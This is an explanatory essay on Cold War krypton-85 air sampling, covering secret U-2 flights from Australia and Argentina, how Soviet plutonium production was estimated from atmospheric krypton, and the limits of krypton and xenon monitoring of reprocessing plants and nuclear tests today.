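### What the hosts and the public heard

In 1958, Argentina and the United States published an agreement that mentioned only "certain meteorological tests". The Argentine government knew that the aircraft were collecting fallout, but it did not know about the krypton. The State Department wrote in 1965 that, as far as it could tell, nobody in the Argentine government had learned the true purpose of the 1960 flights. The department had strictly forbidden telling them in the cables it sent about the flights.

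Australia got a fuller explanation in a secret memorandum that came with the public request. The memorandum said that fallout research was a serious purpose but also cover for another, highly secret programme. Most of it is still classified, and the released passages show only that the secret programme concerned the detection of nuclear activity. Dorling uses the American document of 1965 to identify the programme as krypton sampling. That document was about Argentina, but it describes the same operation's purpose, so the identification is fairly secure. Only a few Australian officials knew about the secret programme. The American ambassador agreed to recommend briefing New Zealand too, but it is unclear whether that briefing ever took place.

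Australian officials worried about whether the cover story would be believed. One in the Defence Department doubted that scientists would accept it, because the results would not seem to justify the obviously high cost. Using U-2s was another problem, because the Soviet Union had shot down Gary Powers's U-2 only two months earlier. According to Burr, most U-2s were grounded after that incident to support a false story about a lost weather aircraft, and the sampling flights then resumed as "weather research". The embassy in Canberra wondered about giving the U-2 another name. The State Department replied that everyone knew what a U-2 looked like and that renaming it would make the United States "a laughing stock".

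The Australians mainly tried to show that the aircraft were not photographing China. Their announcements gave the latitudes of the flights, which were well south of mainland Australia, and the *Age* drew the intended conclusion. The defence minister later had the published range widened from 40–45 to 40–50 degrees south so that people would not think only Tasmania was radioactive.

The arrangement with Australian scientists probably helped more. The national research organisation, CSIRO, put its own filters on the aircraft to test a theory that meteorite dust seeds rain clouds, and the weather bureau got measurements from the empty ocean towards Antarctica. The defence minister emphasised this civilian work in public.

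Not everyone believed him, and in May 1961 about 500 people travelled to East Sale to protest against what they called spy planes. They were right that it was an intelligence operation, but campaigners had guessed that it was preparation for nuclear tests in Australia, and none of them seems to have suspected krypton sampling.

That October the Pentagon drafted a press document listing the isotopes its laboratories looked for, including plutonium, strontium-90 and sodium-22, but not krypton-85. The omission would hardly have stood out, because a filter could catch everything on the list. Officials then decided not to hand out anything.

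In August 1965 the Americans told the Australians that they were moving to Latin America, giving only technical reasons. France was preparing to test bombs in the South Pacific, and the winds would carry the debris towards South America. The new flights, called Quick Dip, operated from Mendoza in Argentina and also sampled krypton. Burr writes that they were meant to measure plutonium production by the "Sino-Soviets", so the krypton total now included a Chinese share. The Argentine government, like the Australian government before it, did not know the flights' purpose.

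### Samplers inside embassies

Some governments did not want to host the sampling aircraft. After China's first atomic test in October 1964, the United States asked Pakistan for standing permission to fly sampling missions from Pakistani bases. President Ayub Khan refused, telling a visiting CIA official that his country could not risk making more enemies.

In January 1962 AFTAC, as AFOAT-1 was by then called, proposed expanding its network of B/20-4 units. Each was the size of a refrigerator, so it could run inside an embassy or consulate without the host government's approval. According to a memorandum that Burr summarises, the units were "heat exchangers" used to measure rare gases such as krypton-85 and refine estimates of world plutonium production.

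Burr also uses the name B/20-4 for the "ground filter units" that the United States placed in embassies from 1964, after the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Those units collected particles from bomb tests, whereas a heat exchanger suggests cooling air to separate its gases. One cabinet may have done both, or the name may have covered two kinds of equipment.

The embassy units could sample the same place week after week without risking a crew. But they collected air at ground level, where a plume from a nearby plant could distort the reading, and they could not sample the stratosphere. They were better suited to filling gaps between flights than to replacing them.

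### Why officials feared a leak

Dorling quotes a source that called krypton's role "the deepest secret of AFOAT-1". Soviet plants had little reason to trap the gas, and officials feared the plants would start doing so if Moscow learned what it revealed.

The Soviet Union had already shown that it would redesign a plant to hide an emission. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a November 1945 letter about the site of the first Soviet plutonium complex from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project. Kurchatov warned that cooling towers at the proposed site would produce a lot of steam, especially in winter, and reveal its location. He wanted to move the complex to Lake Kyzyltash, whose water could cool the reactor without towers. When someone objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, Kurchatov answered that the area was full of lakes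 of much the same shape. The complex was built there. This makes the American worry reasonable, though it does not prove that Soviet engineers could have trapped krypton.

The Americans used krypton from air samples to estimate Soviet plutonium production, one of the country's best-protected figures. Bukharin quotes a former chief engineer at the plutonium plant, who recalled that only the director knew the production plans and that there was only one copy of each document. Workers packed plutonium into boxes without knowing how much was inside. Even a spy in the plant might not have been able to find out how much it produced.

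American estimates also relied heavily on this kind of evidence. Lehman's dissertation, *Nuisance to nemesis*, ranks fallout sampling and related techniques as the most important sources of American strategic intelligence in the early Cold War. If the krypton figures had become unreliable, the United States would have had little to replace them. Officials may also have been concerned about revealing Western plutonium production, which Soviet scientists could have estimated using the same subtraction.

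### What Moscow already knew

Burr states that secrecy had already failed once, when spies at the British embassy told the Soviet Union how the Americans had detected its 1949 test. In his other collection he names Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer in Washington who was working for Moscow. O'Daly (2016), drawing on Goodman, writes in *Living in the shadow* only that Philby "likely" told Moscow that the West knew about the test, not that he explained how it knew. Burr's claim that the method leaked is plausible, since Britain had taken part in the sampling, but Philby's role looks less certain than Burr suggests.

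If it happened, the leak did little damage. Even if the Soviet Union knew that aircraft were collecting bomb dust, it could not stop a bomb exploded in the open from producing any. AFOAT-1 detected the second Soviet test in September 1951. Krypton, by contrast, came out of a factory, where engineers could at least try to catch it. Krypton sampling therefore needed much more secrecy than dust collection, because it depended on the Soviet Union not trying to hide the gas.

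The 1949 leak cannot have included the krypton programme as Maude and Northrup described it in a March 1951 memorandum. Philby had the opportunity to leak that too, though, because he was still in Washington when they wrote the memorandum, which concerned cooperation with his own government. He left a few months later, after two fellow spies, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow. Neither Burr nor Dorling reports that he passed on anything about krypton, but a Soviet physicist who knew that Americans were sampling the air could have thought of it without his help.

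No one could keep the gas itself secret either. Kersting and colleagues have assembled open measurements going back to about 1960, and Soviet scientists were taking their own monthly samples from 1971. The Americans could still hide how much they relied on krypton and what they had concluded from it.

The Air Force did not admit until 1975 that AFTAC ran the detection system. In 2002 the Australian Defence Department refused to release the rest of the 1960 memorandum, saying that the United States still protected the information. The Australian archives upheld the refusal in 2016, although the State Department's description of the krypton flights had by then been public for years.

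## How was Soviet plutonium calculated from krypton-85, and how accurate was the answer?

The subtraction that Maude and Northrup proposed in 1951, with a further term for weapon tests, amounts to this formula:

P = (K - W - T)/r

- K is the world total of all the krypton-85 ever released
- W is the amount released by reprocessing outside the Soviet Union
- T is the amount released by weapon tests
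- r is the krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium, about 17 TBq for the low-burnup fuel of a weapons programme
- P is the plutonium in the fuel that Soviet plants had dissolved

If K were 2 million TBq, W 1 million and T 170,000, the remainder would be 830,000 TBq. Dividing by 17 gives about 49,000 kilograms, or 49 tonnes.

K includes krypton that has since decayed, so analysts have to add that back to the amount in the air. W and T must also be the amounts originally released.

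### Small errors in large numbers

Suppose the world total is 100 ± 5 units and the known releases, W and T together, are 50 ± 3. The remainder is 50. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5² + 3²) = 5.8

The Soviet figure is therefore 50 ± 5.8, an error of about 12 per cent. If the known releases are 90 ± 3 instead, the combined error is still 5.8 but the Soviet figure is only 10, so the error rises to 58 per cent even though the laboratory's measurement is just as good.

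When most of the error is in the world total, the error in the Soviet figure is roughly the error in the total divided by the Soviet share. With the 5 per cent accuracy that AFOAT-1 hoped for in 1951, that gives:

| Soviet share of all krypton-85 | Error in the Soviet figure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% |

In 1951 the Soviet share was near the top of this table. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reconstructs each reactor's plutonium output from declassified Soviet documents and memoirs. Its yearly figures add up to 104 kilograms by the end of 1950. Three reactors at Hanford, running continuously from 1945 to 1950 at their design power of 250 megawatts each, would have made about 1.5 tonnes. On those figures the Soviet share was between 6 and 7 per cent, and a 5 per cent error in the world total would have made the Soviet figure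 104 ± 79 kilograms. At eight kilograms a bomb, that is enough for between 3 and 22 bombs.

A year later Soviet reactors had made 315 kilograms of plutonium. If Western production had reached about 1.8 tonnes, the same measurement would have been wrong by about a third. The method was least accurate when Maude and Northrup proposed it, and it became more accurate as the Soviet Union built more reactors.

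An error in r can also affect the Soviet estimate more than the formula suggests. Suppose the world has separated 100 tonnes of plutonium, half of it Soviet, and the true ratio is 15 TBq per kilogram. The plants have then released 1.5 million TBq. An analyst who assumes a ratio of 17 calculates a world total of 88 tonnes, subtracts the 50 tonnes known to be Western, and gets 38 tonnes for the Soviet Union. A ratio 13 per cent too high has made the Soviet figure 24 per cent too low. The Americans could avoid much of this error by measuring the krypton released by their own plants instead of calculating it from their plutonium output.

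### What the declassified estimates contain

The accuracy of the secret calculation is hard to check because no public document shows both a krypton measurement and the Soviet plutonium figure calculated from it. Burr writes that the government seldom declassifies AFTAC's data once the CIA and other agencies have analysed them, that the CIA has withheld its estimates of the Soviet weapon stockpile, and that AFTAC has refused to release an official history of its first six years.

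Some of the finished estimates are public, though. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), a summary agreed between the intelligence agencies that February, is out in full, including its stockpile tables. It gives the total power of Soviet reactors instead of an amount of plutonium. Diakov calculates that reactors of this kind made about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, which allows a comparison with his reconstruction:

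| Year | Reactor power, CIA | Plutonium that power would make in a year | Plutonium made, Diakov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 900–1,200 MW | 300–390 kg | 307 kg |
| 1953 | 900–1,200 MW | 300–390 kg | 319 kg |
| 1957 (forecast) | 2,100–2,400 MW | 690–790 kg | 746 kg |

The match is very close, especially for 1957, which was forecast more than three years ahead. The conversion assumes that the reactors ran at the stated power all year, but Diakov's list supports the early figures without that assumption. The reactors on his list had a combined power of roughly 900 megawatts at the start of 1952 and 1,200 by the end of that year. The 1957 forecast was slightly less accurate than it appears, because the Soviet Union by then also had several reactors making mainly tritium, which would push the true total above the CIA's range.

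Krypton is an obvious candidate for the source of these numbers because it forms in proportion to the number of fissions, as does a reactor's heat. But the summary does not mention krypton, and its range of about 14 per cent either side is probably narrower than krypton alone would have allowed while the Soviet share was so small. The high-altitude flights had also not started. The analysts presumably combined several kinds of evidence, and nobody outside the agencies can tell how much they relied on krypton.

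Later estimates were less certain. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of an American estimate with figures up to mid-1961, reports that the available evidence gave different totals for Soviet plutonium. The agencies had identified two large production sites, near Kyshtym and near Tomsk, and thought there might be others. There was a third site in tunnels near Krasnoyarsk, where Diakov dates the first reactor to August 1958. By the end of 1960, that reactor had made 857 kilograms. The summary does not explain why the totals differed, but a missing site could have caused such a disagreement. An estimate that added up known sites would leave Krasnoyarsk out, while one based on krypton would include it as soon as the Russians dissolved the fuel, wherever they did so.

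The 1961 figures are for "plutonium equivalent", which counts tritium as well as plutonium, because a reactor can use its spare neutrons to make either one for bombs. American planners counted ten grams of tritium as one kilogram of plutonium. Ten grams of tritium has as many atoms as about 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, so the planners had rounded up. Krypton cannot show which of the two a reactor was making, because the same fissions supply the neutrons for both, so it is better suited to estimating plutonium equivalent than plutonium itself.

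*Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), the same archive's summary of a Top Secret estimate from September 1969, lists power and propulsion reactors as alternative sources of plutonium for Soviet weapons. Once the Soviet Union reprocessed that fuel too, the krypton total would combine emissions from several programmes with different ratios of krypton to plutonium, further complicating the calculation.

### The public estimate of 1985

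Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi published their calculation in Scientific American in 1985. They used air measurements by Wolfgang Weiss and colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Freiburg, which they considered the most comprehensive and accurate in print. They corrected the measurements for decay, then subtracted estimates of the krypton-85 from weapon tests and from reprocessing outside the Soviet Union.

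They had less information than AFTAC, which could ask American plants how much krypton they had released. However, the Department of Energy had recently published the heat output of its plutonium reactors since 1951. The heat output shows how many fissions occurred, and therefore how much plutonium was made and how much krypton formed. They used these figures to estimate that the American weapon stock held about 100 tonnes of plutonium.

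By one estimate, the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States through 1984. If most of the Soviet krypton came from weapons reactors, as most of the American krypton did, the two countries had roughly comparable stocks of weapon plutonium. The Soviet Union also seemed to be making plutonium considerably faster than the United States at that point.

This comparison is safer than an absolute figure because an error in the krypton ratio affects both countries, but it depends heavily on the assumption behind it. *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986), the fuller report, is more careful and describes the Soviet result as a "rough upper-bound estimate". It puts Soviet releases by the end of 1983 at 60 ± 10 million curies. At 37 billion Bq per curie, this is about 2.2 million TBq, with an uncertainty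 of 370,000 TBq. At 17 TBq per kilogram, that would mean 131 ± 22 tonnes of plutonium.

That range depends partly on the ratio used. If some of the krypton came from power-station fuel and the average ratio was 20, the same gas would correspond to only 111 tonnes.

### Checking the answer against reactor histories

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever declared how much plutonium was made for Soviet weapons, so the krypton estimate can only be compared with other estimates. Diakov's is the most useful because it is based on each reactor's power and running time and does not use krypton measurements.

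Some of the histories are detailed. The first reactor at Mayak, the complex near Kyshtym, was designed to run at 100 megawatts and made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948. By January 1949 it was leaking so often that its operators shut it down for about three months to replace the linings of its fuel channels. It averaged 180 megawatts in the early 1950s and ran at 900 from 1965. Other reactors had similar power increases, and the dates and sizes of these increases are often uncertain.

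Diakov estimates that Soviet and Russian reactors made 145 ± 8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium between 1948 and 2010. He works out the error like this:

| Source of error | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| How fast operators raised each reactor's power | ± 5 tonnes |
| The power finally reached, to within 5 per cent | ± 6 tonnes |
| About 150 long shutdowns after fuel or linings overheated or melted | ± 0.75 tonnes |
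| Time taken to start up new reactors | ± 0.3 tonnes |
| All four combined | ± 8 tonnes |

The combination assumes that the errors are independent. If Soviet memoirs tended to exaggerate the power of every reactor, the true error would be larger.

Diakov's yearly tables add up to 93.5 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 1983, while the krypton indicates 131 tonnes if it all came from weapons fuel. The krypton result is 40 per cent too high, and even the bottom of its range, 109 tonnes, is above Diakov's figure. The 1986 report called its result an upper bound, and it is acceptable as one, though it is a poor measurement of weapon plutonium.

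The 1985 comparison with the United States was more accurate. Digges (2004) reports that the United States declared a total output of 112 tonnes of plutonium since 1945. Diakov puts Soviet output at 98 tonnes by the end of 1984 and 119 by the end of 1989. In 1989, visiting American scientists asked Evgeniy Mikerin, who was in charge of Soviet nuclear materials production, how much plutonium his country had made for weapons. He answered "a little bit more than you", which is consistent with these totals.

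The early years are harder to check. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* uses two other fission products, strontium-90 and caesium-137, which Mayak dumped in the River Techa. The plant had discharged about 300,000 curies of each by the end of 1951. At 3.3 curies of strontium and 3.6 of caesium per gram of plutonium, this implies that it had recovered roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium. Diakov's figure for production by then is 315 kilograms, three times as much. Some of the fuel was still cooling or waiting to be dissolved, and the plant also lost about 13 per cent of its plutonium in waste in those years, but these do not seem enough to explain the whole difference. Waste that went somewhere other than the river might account for the rest.

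### Krypton that did not come from weapons fuel

Civil reprocessing is the largest identifiable reason for the krypton estimate being too high. In 1977 the Soviet Union opened RT-1, a plant at Mayak that reprocesses fuel from power stations, submarines, icebreakers and research reactors. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* calculates its releases for 1992 and compares them with those of the weapons plant at Tomsk:

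| Plant, 1992 | Krypton-85 released | Plutonium recovered | Krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (mostly power-station fuel) | 30,000 TBq | 1.04 tonnes | 29 TBq |
| Tomsk (weapons-type fuel) | 16,700 TBq | 1.00 tonnes | 17 TBq |

The two plants recovered almost the same amount of plutonium, but RT-1 released nearly twice as much krypton. An analyst who applied the weapons ratio to RT-1's krypton would report about 1.8 tonnes of bomb plutonium that the Soviet programme never made. In 1992, when most of the weapons reactors had closed, this error would have been larger than the real figure. Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk together recovered about 1.5 tonnes of weapons-type plutonium that year, but an estimate based on the krypton from all three plants would have been 3.3 tonnes.

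Civil fuel mattered less in 1983. Diakov reports that Russia had accumulated 47.7 tonnes of civil plutonium by the end of 2009. If RT-1 had separated it at a constant rate, it would have separated about ten tonnes by the end of 1983 and released as much krypton-85 as the separation of 17 tonnes of weapon plutonium.

The reactors that made mainly tritium would add a little more krypton. If they ran continuously at the powers Diakov lists, by the end of 1983 they would have produced as much krypton as reactors making about six tonnes of plutonium. Including this krypton is correct in an estimate of plutonium equivalent, but it makes an estimate of plutonium itself too high.

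| Up to the end of 1983 | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| All Soviet krypton-85, treated as coming from weapons fuel | 131 ± 22 |
| Rough correction for civil reprocessing | -17 |
| Rough correction for tritium reactors | -6 |
| Remainder | 108 ± 22 |
| Diakov's reactor histories | 93.5 |

With these corrections, the krypton estimate is about 15 per cent above Diakov's, well within its margin of error. The corrections are crude, and the agreement does not prove that either figure is right, but it suggests that the subtraction worked about as well as expected and that much of the earlier discrepancy came from assuming that all the krypton was military.

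Naval fuel causes a more extreme version of the same problem. Submarine reactors can run on highly enriched uranium, which contains little uranium-238 to turn into plutonium but still produces krypton-85 when it fissions. For every tonne of uranium-235 fissioned in this fuel, reprocessing would release about 15,700 TBq of krypton-85, which an analyst would mistake for 920 kilograms of weapon plutonium. Any krypton-85 from American naval fuel that the public estimators failed to subtract would also have been counted as Soviet.

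Storing fuel before reprocessing shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Power-station fuel loses about 18 per cent of its krypton-85 in three years of storage, but the effect was tiny for weapons fuel. Diakov writes that workers began reprocessing the first Mayak fuel after 30 to 40 days of cooling. The fuel would have lost less than 1 per cent of its krypton-85 in that time.

### From plutonium to warheads

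Krypton measures how much plutonium has been in dissolved fuel, including any that the plant then failed to recover. The amount available for weapons is smaller, and the difference grows over time. Diakov works through it for Russia in 2010:

| Weapon-grade plutonium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Made in reactors | 145 |
| Lost in reprocessing waste | -5.5 |
| Lost while making weapon parts | -7 |
| Used in nuclear tests | -3.9 |
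| In research assemblies | -0.5 |
| In warheads on three sunken submarines | -0.1 |
| Remaining stock | 128 |
| Declared surplus to military needs | -34 |
| Other plutonium made after September 1994 and promised not for weapons | -6 |
| Available for weapons | 88 |

Air sampling would not have detected any of these losses or promises. Some of the entries are also guesses. Diakov assumes, based on American losses, that Soviet factories lost about 5 per cent of their plutonium in making weapon parts, and that each of 939 test devices contained four kilograms on average. The last line also depends on politics, because Russia suspended the agreement covering the 34 surplus tonnes in 2016. Even without those tonnes, Russia had far more than the 25 or so that Diakov estimates it needed for the 4,600 warheads it was thought to keep in service or active reserve.

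Bukharin explains that the CIA wanted plutonium and uranium figures so that it could combine them with what it knew of warhead designs to estimate the size of the Soviet arsenal. That last step was imprecise because the same material could produce very different arsenals. In one example from the 1954 estimate, the Soviet stock at the end of 1953 could have made 180 weapons of 40 kilotons each. In another, the same stock could have made 262 weapons, with 12 yielding 1,000 kilotons each, 60 yielding 60 kilotons each and 190 yielding 5 kilotons each. The second arsenal has more than twice the total explosive power of the first.

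The uncertainty in the plutonium estimate adds to this. At four kilograms a warhead, the 22 tonnes of uncertainty in the krypton estimate for 1983 is enough for 5,500 warheads. An estimate that rough could show that the Soviet programme was about as big as the American one, but not whether the Soviets had a thousand warheads more or fewer.

Both sides also made bombs from uranium-235, and enriching uranium releases no krypton. In 1954 the CIA's analysts called their lack of evidence on enrichment one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge of the Soviet programme, and they used an average of several courses the Russians might have taken. The public estimators of 1986 could not produce a figure for Soviet weapon uranium. The American estimate for mid-1961 was equivalent to 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235, while Diakov's tables imply a little over seven tonnes of plutonium at that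 time. A uranium bomb needs more material, and the IAEA's threshold is 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, compared with eight of plutonium. By those thresholds, if the uranium estimate was right, uranium accounted for about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's potential bombs in 1961, and krypton monitoring could not measure it.

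## Can nuclear emissions be hidden, and does krypton monitoring still work?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, where rock holds back the dust, so aircraft lost most of the debris they had been collecting since 1949. Sampling continued because France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also banned underground tests whose debris crossed a border, which gave governments another reason to watch for leaks.

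Monitoring of underground tests came to rely on seismographs, which can give an explosion's time, place and approximate size but cannot show that it was nuclear. Confirming that requires detecting gas, usually xenon, that has leaked up through the rock.

### The xenon network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It has never come into force, but its monitoring network already operates. According to Schoeppner, the network's planners calculated that 80 air-sampling stations would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion, and that 40 would be enough to detect unusual xenon releases anywhere in the world. The stations are 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart. Each costs $1 million to $2 million to build and $100,000 to $200,000 a year to run.

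The network can work with so few stations because radioactive xenon decays within weeks and does not build up in the air. There is still some background xenon downwind of power reactors and medical-isotope factories. *Spurenmessung in der bodennahen Luft*, a German government report by Bieringer, Dalheimer and colleagues on traces of radioactivity in the air, describes the network's only station in central Europe, on a mountain near Freiburg. The station can detect about 0.3 millibecquerels (thousandths of a becquerel) of xenon-133 per cubic metre. Between 2020 and 2023, Germany's own samples contained between 1 and 100 millibecquerels, and the report suggests that a French power station may have caused the highest reading.

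A weak leak from a distant test could therefore go unnoticed among civil releases, or a civil release could be mistaken for a test. Ross and Brander (2025), in *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources*, call this a central challenge of xenon monitoring. They add that telling the sources apart was crucial to interpreting the xenon that stations detected after North Korea's announced tests.

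Very small tests are even harder to detect. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly carried out one on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The organisation later said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far smaller than an explosion of about 500 tons of TNT, the smallest the network can reliably detect, and the data were insufficient to determine their cause. A lack of xenon would not rule out a test, because a small, deep explosion might leak none.

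### Trapping the krypton

Krypton-85 comes from reprocessing plants, so moving nuclear tests underground had almost no effect on the amount released. During the Cold War, American officials feared that Soviet engineers would trap the gas. This is technically possible. Schoeppner reports that experimental systems at plants in the United States and Japan have removed krypton from waste gas, but no plant is known to trap it routinely or to have installed a system to conceal its activity.

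A secret plant that captured its krypton would rely on a costly prototype. The equipment might slow plutonium separation, and a fault could release weeks of stored krypton at once, which would be easier to detect than normal daily releases.

Civil plants have little reason to trap krypton because the radiation doses are low. Schoeppner estimates that all the krypton-85 in the air would cause about 230 cancer deaths over 50 years in a world population of 7.5 billion. No regulation requires existing plants to capture it.

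Operators could also let the krypton decay before dissolving the fuel, but even 32 years of storage would leave an eighth of it. It would be quicker to release the gas only when the wind was blowing away from the monitoring stations. Schoeppner warned in one 2018 study that operators could use weather forecasts to avoid a fixed network, but in another that year, on the Middle East, judged such timing highly unlikely to succeed. The second study covers a known plant with several stations close by, where few winds would carry the gas away from all of them. An operator would have many more opportunities in a sparse network.

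In the review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp is more pessimistic. Kemp finds that nobody has deployed a robust system for detecting secret programmes from environmental traces, partly because simple countermeasures exist, and concludes that long-term verification will need other methods. The review covers many kinds of trace, and for krypton, the gas that known plants release openly has so far been a larger problem than countermeasures.

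### How the background built up

The air contained practically no krypton-85 in 1944. By 2002, according to *Setting a Limit on Anthropogenic Sources of Atmospheric 81Kr*, human activity had released 11.8 million TBq. Korsakov and Tertyshnik cite an estimate that about 5 million TBq remained in the air in December 2001, which means more than half had decayed.

Korsakov and Tertyshnik describe an American forecast that krypton-85 would reach 110 Bq per cubic metre in the decades after 2000, far above actual levels. Some scientists worried that this much radiation would make the air conduct electricity better and affect the climate. The forecast assumed a huge expansion of nuclear power and reprocessing that never happened.

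Releases peaked in the late 1990s and then fell as France reprocessed less fuel. By about 2005 the world was releasing krypton-85 roughly as fast as it decayed, so the level in the air stopped rising. In *Half a century of Krypton-85 activity concentration measured in air*, Bollhöfer, Schlosser and colleagues (2019) used almost 12,000 measurements from 11 stations to estimate that the central European baseline, the level without fresh plumes, stayed at about 1.39 Bq per cubic metre from 2009 to 2014. In a talk on the same measurements, the group estimated that the whole atmosphere held 5.1 million TBq, which would take releases of about 320,000 TBq a year to maintain.

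Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, estimated where the releases came from in 2010:

| Plant | Krypton-85 released in 2010 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| La Hague, France | 226,000 TBq | 64% |
| Mayak RT-1, Russia | 48,600 TBq | 14% |
| Sellafield, Britain | 45,300 TBq | 13% |
| Kalpakkam, India | 11,200 TBq | 3% |
| Zheleznogorsk, Russia | 10,000 TBq | 3% |
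| Trombay, India | 8,000 TBq | 2% |
| Four smaller plants, in Japan, Israel, China and Pakistan | 2,000 TBq | Under 1% |

La Hague and Sellafield together account for 77 per cent of this total. According to Schoeppner's later Middle East study, they released over 90 per cent, which does not fit these figures.

Sellafield has since stopped reprocessing, closing one of its two plants in 2018 and the other in July 2022. Sellafield's *Environmental Performance Review 2025* (2026) reports that krypton-85 releases fell significantly after the second closure. Ending releases of 45,300 TBq a year lowers the 5.1 million TBq in the world's air by less than 1 per cent in the first year, and by about 13 per cent after several decades if other releases stay the same.

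Brander, Ross and colleagues found in *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited* (2025) that the supposedly steady krypton-85 level drifted slightly down until 2011, up until 2017 and then down again, following emissions from La Hague and Sellafield. Bieringer and colleagues report a recent median of about 1.5 Bq per cubic metre near Freiburg. This median includes fresh plumes from La Hague, so the baseline is probably between 1.4 and 1.5.

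New reprocessing plants could reverse the decline. Schoeppner's 2018 survey lists a Russian plant at Zheleznogorsk, then starting up, that can process 250 tonnes of fuel a year, and Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant, which can process 800 tonnes. Korsakov and Tertyshnik estimate that reprocessing releases an average of 180 TBq per tonne of fuel. At that rate, the Russian plant could release 45,000 TBq a year, almost exactly what Sellafield released in 2010, and Rokkasho could release 144,000 TBq. These are upper figures because plants often run below capacity, but Rokkasho alone could more than offset the British closures.

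### Why one small plant is hard to see

The background matters because measurement error grows with it. A laboratory that measures krypton to within 3 per cent has an error of about 0.04 Bq per cubic metre when the air contains 1.4. To avoid false alarms, it has to ignore any increase smaller than several times that error.

*A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (Kemp and Schlosser, 2008) recommends a detection threshold of 0.14 Bq per cubic metre above the baseline. This is 3.4 standard deviations and should give a false alarm in only 0.05 per cent of samples. A plume therefore has to raise the krypton-85 level by about 10 per cent to be detected with confidence. The same equipment could have detected a much weaker plume in 1944, when the air contained far less krypton-85.

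Schoeppner assumes that separating eight kilograms of plutonium, enough for a first bomb, releases at least 128 TBq of krypton-85. Spread through the whole atmosphere, this would add about 0.00004 Bq per cubic metre, a few thousandths of a per cent of the krypton-85 already there. La Hague released 128 TBq every five hours in 2010.

Von Hippel and colleagues estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union had released 2.2 million TBq of krypton-85 by the end of 1983, about 17,000 times as much. Cold War analysts could also wait for the gas to mix through the atmosphere, but finding a hidden plant requires detecting its plume before it mixes. Within a few hundred kilometres, a small plant's plume can no longer be distinguished from today's background. The high-altitude flights that helped measure Soviet production would miss it, because the gas is too dilute by the time it rises that far.

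### Tests near Karlsruhe and Tokai

German scientists measured how quickly detection gets harder with distance. Between 1985 and 1988 they took weekly air samples at five distances from a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe and compared the results with the amount of plutonium the plant was separating. The plant reprocessed power-station fuel, which released 28 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, about twice as much as weapons fuel. Separating four kilograms of plutonium a week at Karlsruhe therefore released about as much krypton-85 as separating eight kilograms a week at a weapons plant.

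| Distance from the plant | Chance that a weekly sample reveals 8 kg of weapons plutonium a week | Smallest rate that could be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

Detection looks much better in the last column than in the middle one. At 130 kilometres, a sample could reveal a plant separating one kilogram a week if the wind blew straight from it, but most samples would miss one separating eight times as much. False alarms were below 3.5 per cent at distances up to 40 kilometres.

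Bollhöfer and colleagues write that winter weather often trapped air in the Rhine valley, so Freiburg, about 130 kilometres south of the Karlsruhe plant, recorded higher krypton-85 peaks than the nearby mountain station. The difference shrank after the plant closed.

Kemp and Schlosser did a similar study in Japan, using air measurements from Tsukuba, about 60 kilometres from the Tokai reprocessing plant. Continuous separation of 100 grams of weapon-grade plutonium a day had a 10 per cent chance of being detected. The chance rose to 50 per cent at 300 grams a day and 80 per cent at 900. Detection in any given sample depended mainly on the weather.

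The Tokai and Karlsruhe studies agree fairly well when their smallest detectable releases are compared. At Tokai this was 45 grams a day, or 315 a week, with a detection chance of only 0.6 per cent, which falls between the Karlsruhe results for 39 and 130 kilometres. Schoeppner instead gives the Tokai minimum as 6,300 grams a week, six times the Karlsruhe figure for a distance more than twice as great, and attributes the difference to local winds. But 6,300 grams a week is the 900 grams a day that Kemp and Schlosser could detect 80 per cent of the time, not the smallest amount they could detect.

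Outside air samples depend too much on the wind to show whether a working plant is separating only as much plutonium as its owners declared. Checking that a closed plant has stayed closed is easier, since any fresh plume would be suspicious. Schoeppner calculates that two or three well-placed stations would be enough to monitor Israel's plant at Dimona. If the plant separated 18 kilograms of plutonium a year at a steady rate, a station in south-western Jordan would detect it on only about 10 per cent of days.

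### Watching North Korea

North Korea's plant at Yongbyon is another known site, but it is hard to monitor from abroad because hills and local winds keep its plumes close by. Schoeppner estimates that the older reactor there makes about eight kilograms of plutonium a year, and that the plant can reprocess a full load of the reactor's fuel, containing 16 to 20 kilograms of plutonium, in four to six months. Detectors outside the country would be unlikely to notice reprocessing at that rate. They would have a chance only if the plant separated about eight kilograms a week.

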